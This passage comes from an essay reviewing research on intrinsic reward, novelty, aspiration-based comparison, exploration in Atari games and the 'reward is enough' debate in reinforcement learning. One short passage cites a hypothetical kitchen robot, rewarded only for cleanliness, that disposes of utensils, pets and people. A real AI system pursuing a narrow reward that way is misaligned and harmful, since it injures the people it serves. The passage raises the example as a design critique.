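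Singh and colleagues describe this as an intrinsic reward for play. But it is not clearly a novelty term, because the agent earns as much for the thousandth opening as for the first. The experiment is good evidence that a reward can usefully include something other than the task score, but weaker evidence on whether the added term should reward novelty.

### Making up for an agent's limits

An added reward term can raise the task score even when that score already measures what the designer wants. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain this gain by the agent's limits. A bounded agent has limited memory, computation, planning depth or learning time, so it may be unable to work out how to raise the score. An added term can lead it towards behaviour it could not have planned. They conjecture that an agent without such limits would gain nothing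 from the added term.

Their first experiment varied the limit directly. A simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors on a 3 × 3 grid. It could see the worm, but could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead. When it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. Sorg and colleagues gave it a reward for eating and a term that depended on how long ago it had last taken the same action in the same place:

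recency term = 1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the action. The novelty term recovers as c grows, so an action last taken two steps ago earns 0.5, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9.

Without the recency term, a bird that could plan only three moves ahead would find no reward in any of its plans when the worm was six moves away, so it would choose at random. The term made it search systematically until the worm came within range. In some cases, a bird with the best mix of the two terms did at least as well as a bird that could plan two moves further but was rewarded only for eating. The recency term made no difference at a planning depth of 0, where the bird didn't plan at all, or from a depth of 8, which was enough to reach any worm, and it helped most at depths in between.

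Three further experiments gave the bird unlimited planning but a poor picture of its world. In one, it could not see the worm until it stood on the same square. In another, it could not tell apart two squares in a dark room. In the last, a fan blew it away from the worm, but its model assumed that its movements did not depend on where the worm was. The table gives the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps:

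| World | Random moves | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The reference agent in the first world remembered which corridors it had already checked. In the other worlds, the reference agent was the best one that avoided the troublesome squares.

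With the worm hidden, the bird rewarded only for eating did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random, probably because it kept returning to where it had last found a worm, the one place the next worm never appears. The best reward gave recency a weight of 0.989 and eating 0.147. Because the worm kept moving, the bird did best if it never stopped exploring, so a bonus that faded with training would have been a mistake.

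In the dark room experiment, Sorg and colleagues tested one reward term for errors in the bird's model and another for actions it had rarely tried. The best weights were −0.963 for model errors, 0.047 for rare actions and 0.267 for eating, so the bird was penalized for going where its predictions failed. Many curiosity methods reward this. A bird rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. With the penalty for model errors, the bird took the long way around instead.

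The weights also carried over from one world to another. An agent using the reward tuned for the dark room got 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in the world with the fan, and a version with rounded weights did well in both worlds. The two worlds were similar, though, and the researchers had built both to expose particular weaknesses.

Another test used Acrobot, an existing task in which an agent swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every level of detail in the agent's value estimates except the coarsest. Height is not a novelty term, so this result supports the claim about limits more than the case for curiosity.

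Searching over rewards before the agent starts can take thousands of simulated lifetimes. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) therefore introduces a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is learning.

### A difference of degree

These experiments led Barto, Singh and Lewis to reject a sharp division between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, they argue that both arise in the same way, because a process that adjusts rewards to improve success will favour anything that helps. They call a reward for eating extrinsic because eating contributes to success directly, and a reward for playing with boxes intrinsic because playing contributes indirectly, through what the agent learns. Other activities fall between these two.

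They also reject distinguishing intrinsic from extrinsic reward by whether it comes from inside or outside the agent. This test fails for animals because, as Dayan also argues, animals do all their evaluating internally. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a learning algorithm works the same way whatever produces its reward signal.

Evolution seems to have built in the reward for exploring, presumably because exploration helped animals to survive and reproduce. Singh and colleagues cite evidence against the alternative, that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a connection. A learned reward also loses its power unless the animal keeps experiencing it together with the original one, but the chance to explore stays rewarding without this pairing. Rats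 have even crossed electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places.

The continuum classifies rewards by their purpose, not by what they depend on, so hedonic and novelty terms remain distinct. Barto and colleagues treat the fixed reward for opening a box as intrinsic, but like a hedonic term, it does not change as the agent gains experience.

### Rewarding habituation and comparison

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the optimal reward method to ask why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. They built a reward from three parts:

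reward = w₁ × Objective + w₂ × Expect + w₃ × Compare

- Objective is r, the points the agent earns for the task.
- Expect is r − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the agent's value estimate for taking action a in state s.
- Compare is r − ρ, where ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets.

Expect makes the agent habituate, because the agent's estimate rises as a good outcome becomes familiar. Expect resembles the reward prediction error but leaves out the value of the next state. Compare measures each outcome against an aspiration that only the designer changes. If the agent earns 1 point when its estimate is 0.8 and its aspiration is 0.9, Expect is 0.2 and Compare is 0.1.

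The agents lived in grids with walls, where food earned 1 point and poison cost 1. Some squares were sinkholes, which earned nothing but were very hard to leave. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a range of aspiration levels. They also tuned how fast each agent learned and how often it acted at random. The table gives the average task score over 100 versions of each world for the best agent of each kind:

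| World | Objective only | Expect only | Compare only | Expect and Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7, agent moved to a random square after reaching food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

In a larger world of 13 × 13 squares, where food was harder to find, the agents without Compare did very poorly. Agents with Compare alone scored 103, those with Expect and Compare scored 130, and those with all three parts scored 134.

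The advantage of Compare is too large to be luck. The benefit of adding Expect when the food moved is less certain, because the difference of 177 points is only about twice its standard error and the researchers could pick the best from more settings of the combined reward. They also used the same 100 worlds to choose the best settings and to score them. The benefit of Expect is clearer in the 13 × 13 world.

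Dubey and colleagues treat the reward an agent receives at each moment as its happiness. By this measure, the agent with Compare was unhappy at first, because almost everything fell short of its aspiration, and became happier once it learned to reach the food. The agent with only Expect had a few brief highs and otherwise stayed at about the same level, like a person on the hedonic treadmill. The agents with the highest task scores were generally somewhat unhappy.

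The finding of unhappiness depends on treating a reward of zero as neutral. Compare subtracts ρ from every reward, so a positive ρ reduces happiness by definition. Daswani and Leike's objection applies here, since adding or subtracting a constant need not change an agent's best behaviour. The evidence for faster learning doesn't depend on treating zero as neutral.

### Why disappointment leads to exploration

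Dubey and colleagues illustrate the effect with four squares in a row, where the agent starts on the first and the food is on the fourth. All the agent's value estimates start at 0. An agent rewarded only for food gets nothing on the first two squares, so their estimates stay at 0 and it has no reason to prefer going forwards to going back. With an aspiration of 0.95, the agent gets −0.95 on each empty square. Its estimates for the squares it has tried fall below 0, while those for untried squares stay at 0, so it keeps moving until it finds the food, which earns 0.05.

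In an endless task, a fixed aspiration changes only how the agent learns, because its first estimates are now too high. In fact, an agent rewarded only for food would make the same choices if all its estimates started at:

k = ρ/(1 − γ)

To see this, let Q be the estimate for the current action and Q′ the best estimate for the next state. If both are higher by k, the prediction error becomes:

r + γ(Q′ + k) − (Q + k) = (r − ρ) + γQ′ − Q

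The right-hand side is the error of the agent with Compare. If ρ is 0.95 and γ is 0.99, k is 95. The disappointed agent therefore acts like one that starts by believing every action is worth 95 points and tries them all before giving up that belief. Dubey and colleagues report a separate analysis in which comparison could not be reduced to optimistic starting estimates. That may be true for other starting values, for a changing aspiration or when Expect is included. But for a fixed aspiration in one unbroken lifetime, comparison is algebraically equivalent to optimistic starting estimates.

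The same effect appeared in the boxes experiment, where the best reward based only on eating included a small penalty for being hungry. Singh and colleagues attribute the agent's efficient exploration with this reward to optimistic first estimates.

Compare is hedonic in form, because a new agent and an experienced one receive the same reward for the same outcome. The agent explores because its value estimates are still higher for whatever it has not tried. It would not stay at the coin screen in the robot's hall, since a surprising flip gives no more reward than a predictable one. But Compare does not reward learning itself, and Dubey and colleagues regard it as a complement to curiosity. Curiosity can work without any task reward, while comparison helps the agent make better use of the rewards that exist.

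The estimates also show why comparison helps when food moves. Suppose each part of the reward has a weight of 1, the agent has fully learned the value of staying at the food, and each new experience corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error. The estimate is then 100 with Objective, 5 with Compare, and 1.04 with Expect and Compare together. If the food disappears, the agent will try an action it has never taken once its estimate for staying drops below 0. That takes 52 steps without food with Compare and 7 with both parts. With Objective alone, the estimate shrinks by only 0.1% a step and never reaches 0, so the agent can find the food again only through random moves.

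### Where comparison fails

The aspiration level has to suit the environment. With an aspiration of −0.1, the agent gets 0.1 on every empty square, so it is rewarded for staying where it is and will probably never find the food. An aspiration that is too high makes every square seem bad, and the agent can learn to avoid the food itself.

This happened in a simplified version of the 13 × 13 world, where reaching the food sent the agent back to the start. The more often the agent ate, the more often it was disappointed at the start, until it began to avoid the food. From the square next to the food, one trained agent took three steps to reach it instead of one. Adding Expect reduced the problem, because an agent that expects something bad and gets nothing is pleasantly surprised. The score rose from 132 to 145. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through the agent's life also helped. Dubey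 and colleagues describe this as better than adding Expect, but report the same average of 145.15 for both.

In a simpler task with no places to explore, the agent chose 5,000 times among ten options with random payoffs. When the best option was clearly better than most, an agent with a fixed aspiration of 3.5 scored 4,649, against 4,384 without one. Raising the aspiration gradually to 3.5 increased the score to 4,796. A standard algorithm that gives a bonus to options it has tried less often scored 4,876. A direct measure of what the agent has yet to learn can therefore guide exploration better than disappointment.

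Comparing payoffs with an aspiration did not help the agents when all ten options were nearly equally good. They scored 4,786 with a fixed aspiration, 4,791 with a changing one and 4,792 with none. But with an aspiration of 3.5, an average payoff of about 0.96 counted as a loss of about 2.5 under the researchers' definition of how a payoff feels. They compare this with the "paradox of choice", in which people with many similar options become dissatisfied without choosing any better.

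When the payoffs drifted constantly, an agent with a fixed aspiration scored lower than one with no aspiration (30,880 points against 32,220). An agent whose aspiration rose by 0.005 at every step scored highest, with 34,609, but its happiness kept falling even as its task score improved. The designer set all the aspiration levels, and the agents could not adjust them. Dubey and colleagues caution against applying the results directly to human happiness.

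### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers can test thousands of reward functions in small grid worlds, but these tests may exaggerate the value of a term that suits such worlds. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard larger test. To earn the first points, the player must climb down ladders, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key. A wrong move usually means losing a life, so an agent that acts at random almost never receives a reward.

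*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) trained an agent that matched or beat a professional games tester at many Atari games with only the game score as its reward. The agent scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al., 2016) tested an agent on that game with and without a bonus based on estimated visit counts. The agent explored 15 of the first level's 24 rooms with the bonus and 2 without it.

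In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained an agent to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using random network distillation, which adds a reward for novelty. The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for a similar agent that learned from the score alone and about 4,750 for an average human player. It occasionally completed the first level. This was strong evidence that a novelty term can help in this kind of game, although the same method scored about zero on Pitfall!, another Atari game with rare rewards.

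In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga and colleagues (2020) tested several exploration bonuses across the Atari games. The bonuses helped greatly on Montezuma's Revenge, but over the wider set of games they brought no meaningful gain over occasional random moves. The methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse on games where exploration was easy. Researchers who developed their methods on that game had partly tuned them to it.

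*Agent57* (2020), by Badia and colleagues, was the first system to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It learned a range of policies with different weights on novelty and chose among them as it played, so the designers did not have to choose a single weight. It needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, or about 42 years at normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), by Kapturowski and colleagues, reduced this to 390 million frames, or about 75 days.

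*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet et al., 2021) describes Go-Explore, an algorithm that scored over 43,000 on Montezuma's Revenge without knowledge specific to the game. Go-Explore kept a list of situations it had reached, returned to promising ones and explored from there. It used novelty to choose where to resume the search, but did not give the agent a reward for it. Adding a novelty term to the reward is therefore an effective way to explore games like this one, but not the only way.

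### Whether curiosity can arise from collecting reward

In all these experiments, the designer either added an exploratory term or searched for one. An agent might also learn to seek new things because this has led to reward. Many researchers doubt that such learning could explain natural curiosity. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) notes that the spontaneous babbling movements of newborns and the curiosity of young children seem hard to explain as the pursuit of external reward.

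*Towards a Unified Framework for Investigating Intrinsic Motivation*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports a first attempt to test the idea. The agents collected rewards in a grid with two rooms joined by a corridor. They started in a room with few rewards, and the other room had more. The starting room also contained an object that gave no reward but unlocked the richer room when visited. The object's identity and position changed between trials, so the agents could not succeed by memorising them.

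Several kinds of neural network learned the task and became attracted to the object. The researchers interpret this attraction as an emerging intrinsic preference for something unrewarding. They plan to give people the same task.

The result is preliminary, and the abstract gives no figures. The agents may also have been drawn to the object only because visiting it led to more reward. A stronger test would place the trained agents in a world where objects unlock nothing and let them choose between a familiar object and a new one. If they kept choosing the new one, at least for a while, they would have learned a general preference for novelty from a reward that contained no novelty term.

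## Whether pleasure alone can produce general intelligence

If an agent can come to like new things just by collecting ordinary rewards, a designer may not need a novelty term. A bolder claim is that pleasure alone can produce general intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts.

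The claim that pleasure alone can produce general intelligence is trivially true under broad hedonism, which counts a reward for novelty as pleasure. Under narrow hedonism, whether it is true depends on what "alone" means.

"Pleasure alone" can mean that pleasure is the agent's only final goal or that it is the only training signal. In the first case, a robot that seeks only charge can still learn a map of the flat by predicting what its camera will show and correcting its mistakes, then use the map to find docks. The second is a much stronger claim, because the robot would have to learn everything through its rewards and couldn't use its prediction errors to learn the map.

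Whether pleasure alone can produce general intelligence also depends on the agent and its environment. An ideal agent works out the best plan from everything it knows, which a bounded agent cannot always do. In a flat with one dock where nothing ever changes, either kind could earn all the available reward by learning a single route, and would have no reason to learn anything else.

### Exploring as a means to pleasure

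Even without a curiosity term, an ideal agent explores whenever it expects exploring to increase its total reward. Suppose a robot has ten steps left and knows a source that gives 1 point per step. It has never tried a second source, which has a 0.2 probability of giving 3 points at every step and a 0.8 probability of never giving any. Switching between them takes no time.

If the robot stays at the known source, it earns 10 points. If it tries the other one first, it earns 30 when that source is good. When the source is empty, the robot loses one step and earns 9 points from the known source. On average, trying it first is worth:

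0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2

The first step at the new source earns only 0.6 points on average, less than the known source gives. The robot tries it anyway because it can use what it finds out on the nine steps that follow. With fewer steps left, the advantage disappears:

| Steps left | Stay at the known source | Try the new source first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 |
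| 10 | 10 | 13.2 |

In an endless run with discount factor γ, staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) and trying the new source first is worth (0.6 + 0.8γ)/(1 − γ). Trying is better whenever γ is above 0.5, so only a sufficiently patient robot explores.

The same arithmetic gives the value of information. If the robot could look through a window and see whether the new source was good, it would earn 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points on average, so the look is worth 0.8 points. If the known source gave 4 points a step, the look would be worth nothing, because the robot would stay put whatever it saw. A reward for information gain would average 0.72 bits for the look in both cases.

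This agrees with the conjecture of Sorg, Singh and Lewis that an agent without limits gains nothing from an added reward term. But the example assumes much of the intelligence that pleasure is supposed to produce, since the robot already knows how likely the source is to be good, how much reward it would give, and how to plan around the result. The example shows that pleasure can direct an intelligent agent's curiosity, but not that pleasure can make an agent intelligent.

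A bounded robot can easily miss the better source. If it looks only one step ahead, it compares 1 point with 0.6 and stays. If it learns value estimates that start at 0, the known source soon looks better than the untried one, and only a random move will take it elsewhere. Planning also becomes much harder as the number of sources grows. With 20 sources, each of which the robot may know to be good, know to be empty or not have tried, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible states of knowledge. Mathematicians have found shortcuts for some simple problems of this kind, but not for everything a robot might try in a city.

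### Why a simple reward might be enough

Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their argument concerns agents that have to learn. They expect an agent that pursues a simple reward in a complicated world to develop these abilities without a separate reward for each. This is a stronger claim than saying that a designer can get a behaviour, such as producing grammatical sentences, by rewarding it directly.

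A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead thieves. An agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects might start by learning to recognise pebbles. To collect more, it might go on to study the tides, quarry stone, persuade people to help and found a company.

"Reward Is Enough" takes its main evidence from AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of them together and found openings that were new to human players.

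Silver and colleagues also conjecture that trial and error in a rich environment could produce general intelligence in practice. They do not guarantee how quickly an agent would learn, and they acknowledge that people can construct environments where learning fails. Their hypothesis covers any reward, so a novelty term would not contradict it, but most of their example rewards are narrow: food, cleanliness, battery life and pebbles.

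The reasoning works best for an agent that comes close to the highest possible reward, because a less successful agent can get by without the abilities. Bacteria find food in the same complicated world as squirrels, and squirrels manage without language. So hunger in a complicated world does not by itself produce general intelligence. The body, learning mechanism and time available also matter. Silver and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect different rewards and environments to produce different forms of intelligence, such as echolocation in bats.

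They also argue that the choice of reward matters little. That seems too strong, because the reward has to remain hard to earn. A robot rewarded for keeping its battery charged has nothing more to gain if the battery is always full, whereas one rewarded for collecting pebbles can always look for another.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose building agents that learn over long lives from "grounded" rewards, which measure the effects of an action. For example, a reward for a cake recipe is grounded if it comes from somebody who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, but not if it comes from an expert who only reads the recipe. Relying on the expert's judgement limits the agent, which can never earn reward for an idea that the expert fails to appreciate. Their list of possible signals includes hunger, pleasure and pain,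 along with profit, exam results and energy use.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" repeats the argument that a single signal, pursued very effectively, may be enough for broad intelligence. But it doesn't recommend building a general assistant that way, because users will want to give the assistant many different goals. It proposes a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fit, these could be heart rate, sleep and step counts. The network then adjusts the combination according to how satisfied the user is. The user's feedback is the single final objective, and the network builds a richer reward from which the agent learns to meet that objective.

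Silver and Sutton also expect agents to need dedicated exploration methods. They credit methods based on optimism or curiosity with keeping earlier agents from getting stuck in poor behavior, and they call for new methods that work in the real world. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round.

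### When rewards are rare

An agent cannot learn from a reward that it never receives. Suppose a reward requires 20 correct moves in a row, with four options at each move. An agent that moves at random will succeed about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) attempts. If its value estimates start at 0, every prediction error before its first success is also 0, so it learns nothing about which moves were good. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which agents trained on the score alone did badly, presents the same difficulty.

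Silver and colleagues reply that an effective agent can use other signals. It can learn value estimates that credit it for getting closer to a reward, predict its observations so that it can plan, and watch other agents. Value estimates help only after the agent has received its first reward. Prediction and watching others can help earlier, but then the agent is learning from something besides reward. Their reply therefore supports pleasure as the only final goal but not as the only training signal.

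Many rewards are also more frequent than this. Hunger, for example, changes with every meal eaten or missed. AlphaZero plays against itself, so every game of Go has a winner however badly both sides play, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. It could do without a novelty term partly because self-play kept supplying problems of the right difficulty. Few problems outside games come with an opponent that stays matched to the learner.

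### Circularity and behaviourism

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objects that Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is circular. They describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compares them to the student in a Molière play who explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

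The objection is right if intelligence means getting reward. It does not apply to the claim that a reward for food will produce memory, planning and language, because that reward is defined without reference to any of them. An experimenter could reward an agent only for collecting pebbles and then test what else it can do. A failure would prove little, because a defender could say that the environment was not rich enough or the agent not powerful enough, and Silver and colleagues don't specify how much of either is needed.

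Roitblat also likens the hypothesis to the behaviourism of B. F. Skinner, who explained what people do and say by past reinforcement. In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that such explanations could fit any response. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would assume that the person had once been rewarded for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. If the person said "hideous" instead, he would assume the same about that word and a different feature.

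Silver and colleagues distinguish their approach from behaviourism because their agents can build and use internal states. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers that even radical behaviourists accepted internal states but gave them a secondary role. He may be right about the history, but a resemblance to behaviourism doesn't refute the hypothesis. Chomsky complained that nobody could identify the rewards behind an utterance, but the designer of an artificial agent can record every reward it receives, change them and see what happens.

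Glukhov takes his examples from economics. He argues that typical innovators can expect little personal gain, or even a small loss, and that criminals persist although other activities would pay them much better. Both examples count against income as the reward. A defender could add personal fulfilment or a sense of calling to the reward, but Glukhov replies that it then becomes impossible to say what people are maximising. Moving from narrow to broad hedonism in this way saves the hypothesis by removing most of its content.

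He also points out that a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness could get rid of the utensils, pets and people that make the mess. This is a good reason not to build the robot but a weaker reason to doubt the hypothesis, since a robot that could do all this would be highly capable.

His remark that a robot can't learn by trial and error not to kill people is more relevant. To avoid mistakes that it must not make even once, the robot needs knowledge that it did not learn from its own rewards. Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge must be innate. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. Evolution gave the gazelle that knowledge, and a robot would need to get its knowledge from a designer or from other people's experience.

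### Where new behaviour comes from

Roitblat argues that reward can only select among actions that an agent already has. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however much that would benefit it. AlphaZero began with the rules, a way to represent the board, the possible moves and a method for searching them. It never had to discover that it was playing a game, and it could not have learned Monopoly. In Roitblat's view, a general intelligence must invent its own ways of representing problems, but human designers still do this for current systems.

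An agent needs some basic actions, but it can combine them into behaviour that nobody supplied. A program that can type 50 characters can produce 50¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 characters, and some of these are useful programs that no one has written. A reward can identify a good program once the agent has tried it, but the agent still needs an efficient way to find it, so Roitblat's objection raises the problem of exploration again.

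In *Building artificial intelligence*, a short note on Roitblat's article, Stephen Downes observes that neural networks have repeatedly done what critics had called conceptually impossible. This is a reason to be cautious about calling anything impossible, but it does not support reward in particular, because many of those networks learned in other ways.

### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to representing everything an agent seeks as a single number. Suppose a robot with no charge and no coolant has three plans:

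| Plan | Charge gained | Coolant gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a robot can choose A, which gives 10 units of charge, B, which gives 10 units of coolant, or C, which gives 4 units of each. If it needs some of both to keep working, it should choose C. But with a weight of w on charge and 1 − w on coolant, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C scores 4. Either A or B scores at least 5 whatever the weight, so a robot that maximizes a weighted sum never chooses C.

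This is a limit of weighted sums, and Keramati and Gutkin's drive function avoids it while still producing a single number. With setpoints of 10 and the exponents used earlier (n = 4 and m = 2), plans A and B leave the robot with a drive of 100, while C leaves it with about 51. A robot rewarded for reducing that drive would therefore choose C.

Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, where no amount of cleanliness makes up for any loss of safety. No single number can represent such a priority if both quantities vary continuously. But if safety came in whole units and cleanliness ran from 0 to 100, giving each unit of safety 101 points would be enough.

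Vamplew and colleagues' point about changing goals is harder to answer. An agent that learns a separate value for each objective can switch as soon as its priorities change, but one that has seen only the total reward has to learn again. They expect this need to relearn to limit how well a single-reward agent copes with new tasks. A planning agent could calculate new values from its model of the world, but only if the model had kept track of the things that now matter.

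They also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success, yet it has given animals many separate drives, including hunger, thirst and the need for company, and no overriding desire to reproduce. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, so they doubt that one signal could cover both. A single reward that depends on the state of the body could give each need the right urgency, although keeping the needs separate may make learning easier.

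If Vamplew and colleagues' objection to a single numerical reward succeeds, it is a reason to give an agent several pleasures, but it leaves open whether the agent also needs curiosity. An agent with separate rewards for food, water and company still has only hedonic terms. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that a single number is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation.

### Discovery without end

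Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, come closer to an argument for novelty. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the system's product number T after seeing the first t products:

- The products are novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later product T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
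- They are learnable if seeing more of them always helps, so that L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t′ lies between t and T.

For example, someone who has seen ten of an inventor's machines might predict the 20th with an error of 4 and the 30th with an error of 6. The inventions are novel because the later machine is harder to predict. If seeing five more machines lowers her error for the 20th to 3, the inventions are also learnable. A screen of random dots stops being novel once the observer knows the odds. If somebody keeps switching the screen to unrelated channels, it is no longer learnable, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict later ones.

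Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman intelligence must go beyond what people already know, because by definition it can do a wide range of tasks better than any person. They expect that training on ever larger fixed collections of human data won't achieve this, so the system will have to create knowledge and test it against evidence.

But a system can be open-ended without a reward for novelty. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, learned by playing to win, and its successive versions kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn from. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended, but only in the narrow domain of Go.

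Another of their examples is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. The training program prioritised tasks with the most potential for learning. This served the same purpose as a novelty drive, but it changed what the agent practised without adding anything to its reward. Even so, novelty began to level off after about a month because the tasks and the size of the network were limited.

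The argument therefore gives designers a reason to keep supplying the agent with new problems it can learn from. A novelty term can do this, as can a good curriculum or an improving opponent. The argument also concerns superhuman intelligence, whereas a person can be generally intelligent without ever discovering anything new to humanity.

### Variety as the goal

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, by Moreno-Bote and colleagues, argues for putting intrinsic motivation above pleasure. Their main example is the maximum occupancy principle, under which food and water are means to more varied behaviour.

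Moreno-Bote and colleagues compare two simulated four-legged "ants". One earned reward in proportion to its speed to the right, and eventually it only ran right. The other earned reward for varied actions and results, and it walked, turned, rotated and jumped. The researchers conclude that maximising an ordinary reward makes behaviour collapse into a few patterns.

Running right is the correct response to that reward when the environment offers nothing else, so the comparison is better evidence about poor environments than about pleasure. A fixed rule can produce varied behaviour in a richer environment. A chess program that always makes the same move in the same position still plays different games against different opponents. Variety is also not the same as ability. The second ant may have more skills to draw on when its task changes, but the comparison does not measure how well either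 ant learns a new task.

The evidence from animals is stronger. Monkeys give up rewards for information that leads to no further reward, and rats prefer exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food. Zebrafish keep moving when every place is equally rewarding and there is prey nearby. These findings make it hard to explain animal behaviour by immediate bodily needs alone, but they do not show that intelligence requires a separate drive to explore. Such a drive may have evolved because animals with limited cognitive capacity cannot calculate, as the ideal robot did, when exploration will be worthwhile.

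Moreno-Bote and colleagues also raise a problem of infinite regress: if every goal needs a higher goal to explain it, the explanations never end. They end the regress with a single permanent objective, the pursuit of variety. A permanent objective of staying close to the body's setpoints would end it equally well. They accept that an agent could explore as a means to greater reward, so the regress alone does not establish which objective belongs at the top.

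### Learning without reward

The objection from rare rewards would be much weaker if agents could learn a great deal before receiving any reward. In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett let rats wander through a maze without food. When he later introduced food, their performance improved abruptly, which suggested that they had already learned the layout. Edward Tolman extended this work and called the effect latent learning. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Charles Honzik, some rats first found food on the eleventh day. They were soon making about as few errors as rats that had found food every day.

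If a vacuum robot learned only value estimates, they would stay at 0 until a dock appeared, and the robot would then need many trips to learn a route. A robot that had also recorded which room leads to which could plan a route as soon as it found the dock.

The rats may have received rewards that the experimenters did not intend, such as the satisfaction of exploring or the relief of leaving the maze, so the experiments do not show what made the rats explore. They do show that the rats could learn the layout without a food reward, although food affected how they used what they knew. These results are consistent with an animal whose final goal is pleasure, but not with one that learns only from the reward the experimenter provides.

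Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They began GRPO training with a phase in which nothing checked the answers. Every answer received an advantage of 1, so the model learned from its own output whether it was right or wrong, while a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. They then switched to ordinary rewards. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on six sets of mathematics problems:

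| Model | Before training | Unrewarded only | Rewarded throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

All six models improved without reward, and all finished with slightly higher scores when the unrewarded phase came first. This final advantage is uncertain, because it was only 0.4 to 3.1 points and the researchers reported the best average from each run. The largest gain, for Qwen 1.5B, came mostly from five extra correct answers on two tests with 30 and 40 problems.

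The comparison with rats is also loose. The rats could see the maze, but the unrewarded models received no new information about mathematics. The models may have become better at using what they already knew, or at giving answers in the expected form. On one set of school problems, Llama 8B's score rose from 23.0% to 64.4% without reward, yet Meta had reported about 84% for the same model under different test conditions. Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that the unrewarded phase should help, but it assumes that the words the model has come to favour more than a reference version of itself does are the more useful ones. Where that is false, training on unchecked answers could reinforce mistakes.

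### What language models learn before any reward

Language models are better evidence that learning need not depend on reward, because they acquire their breadth by learning to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, before any reward training. Silver and Sutton write that training on human data gave agents a wide range of abilities, while earlier agents that learned by trial and error in simulations had narrower successes.

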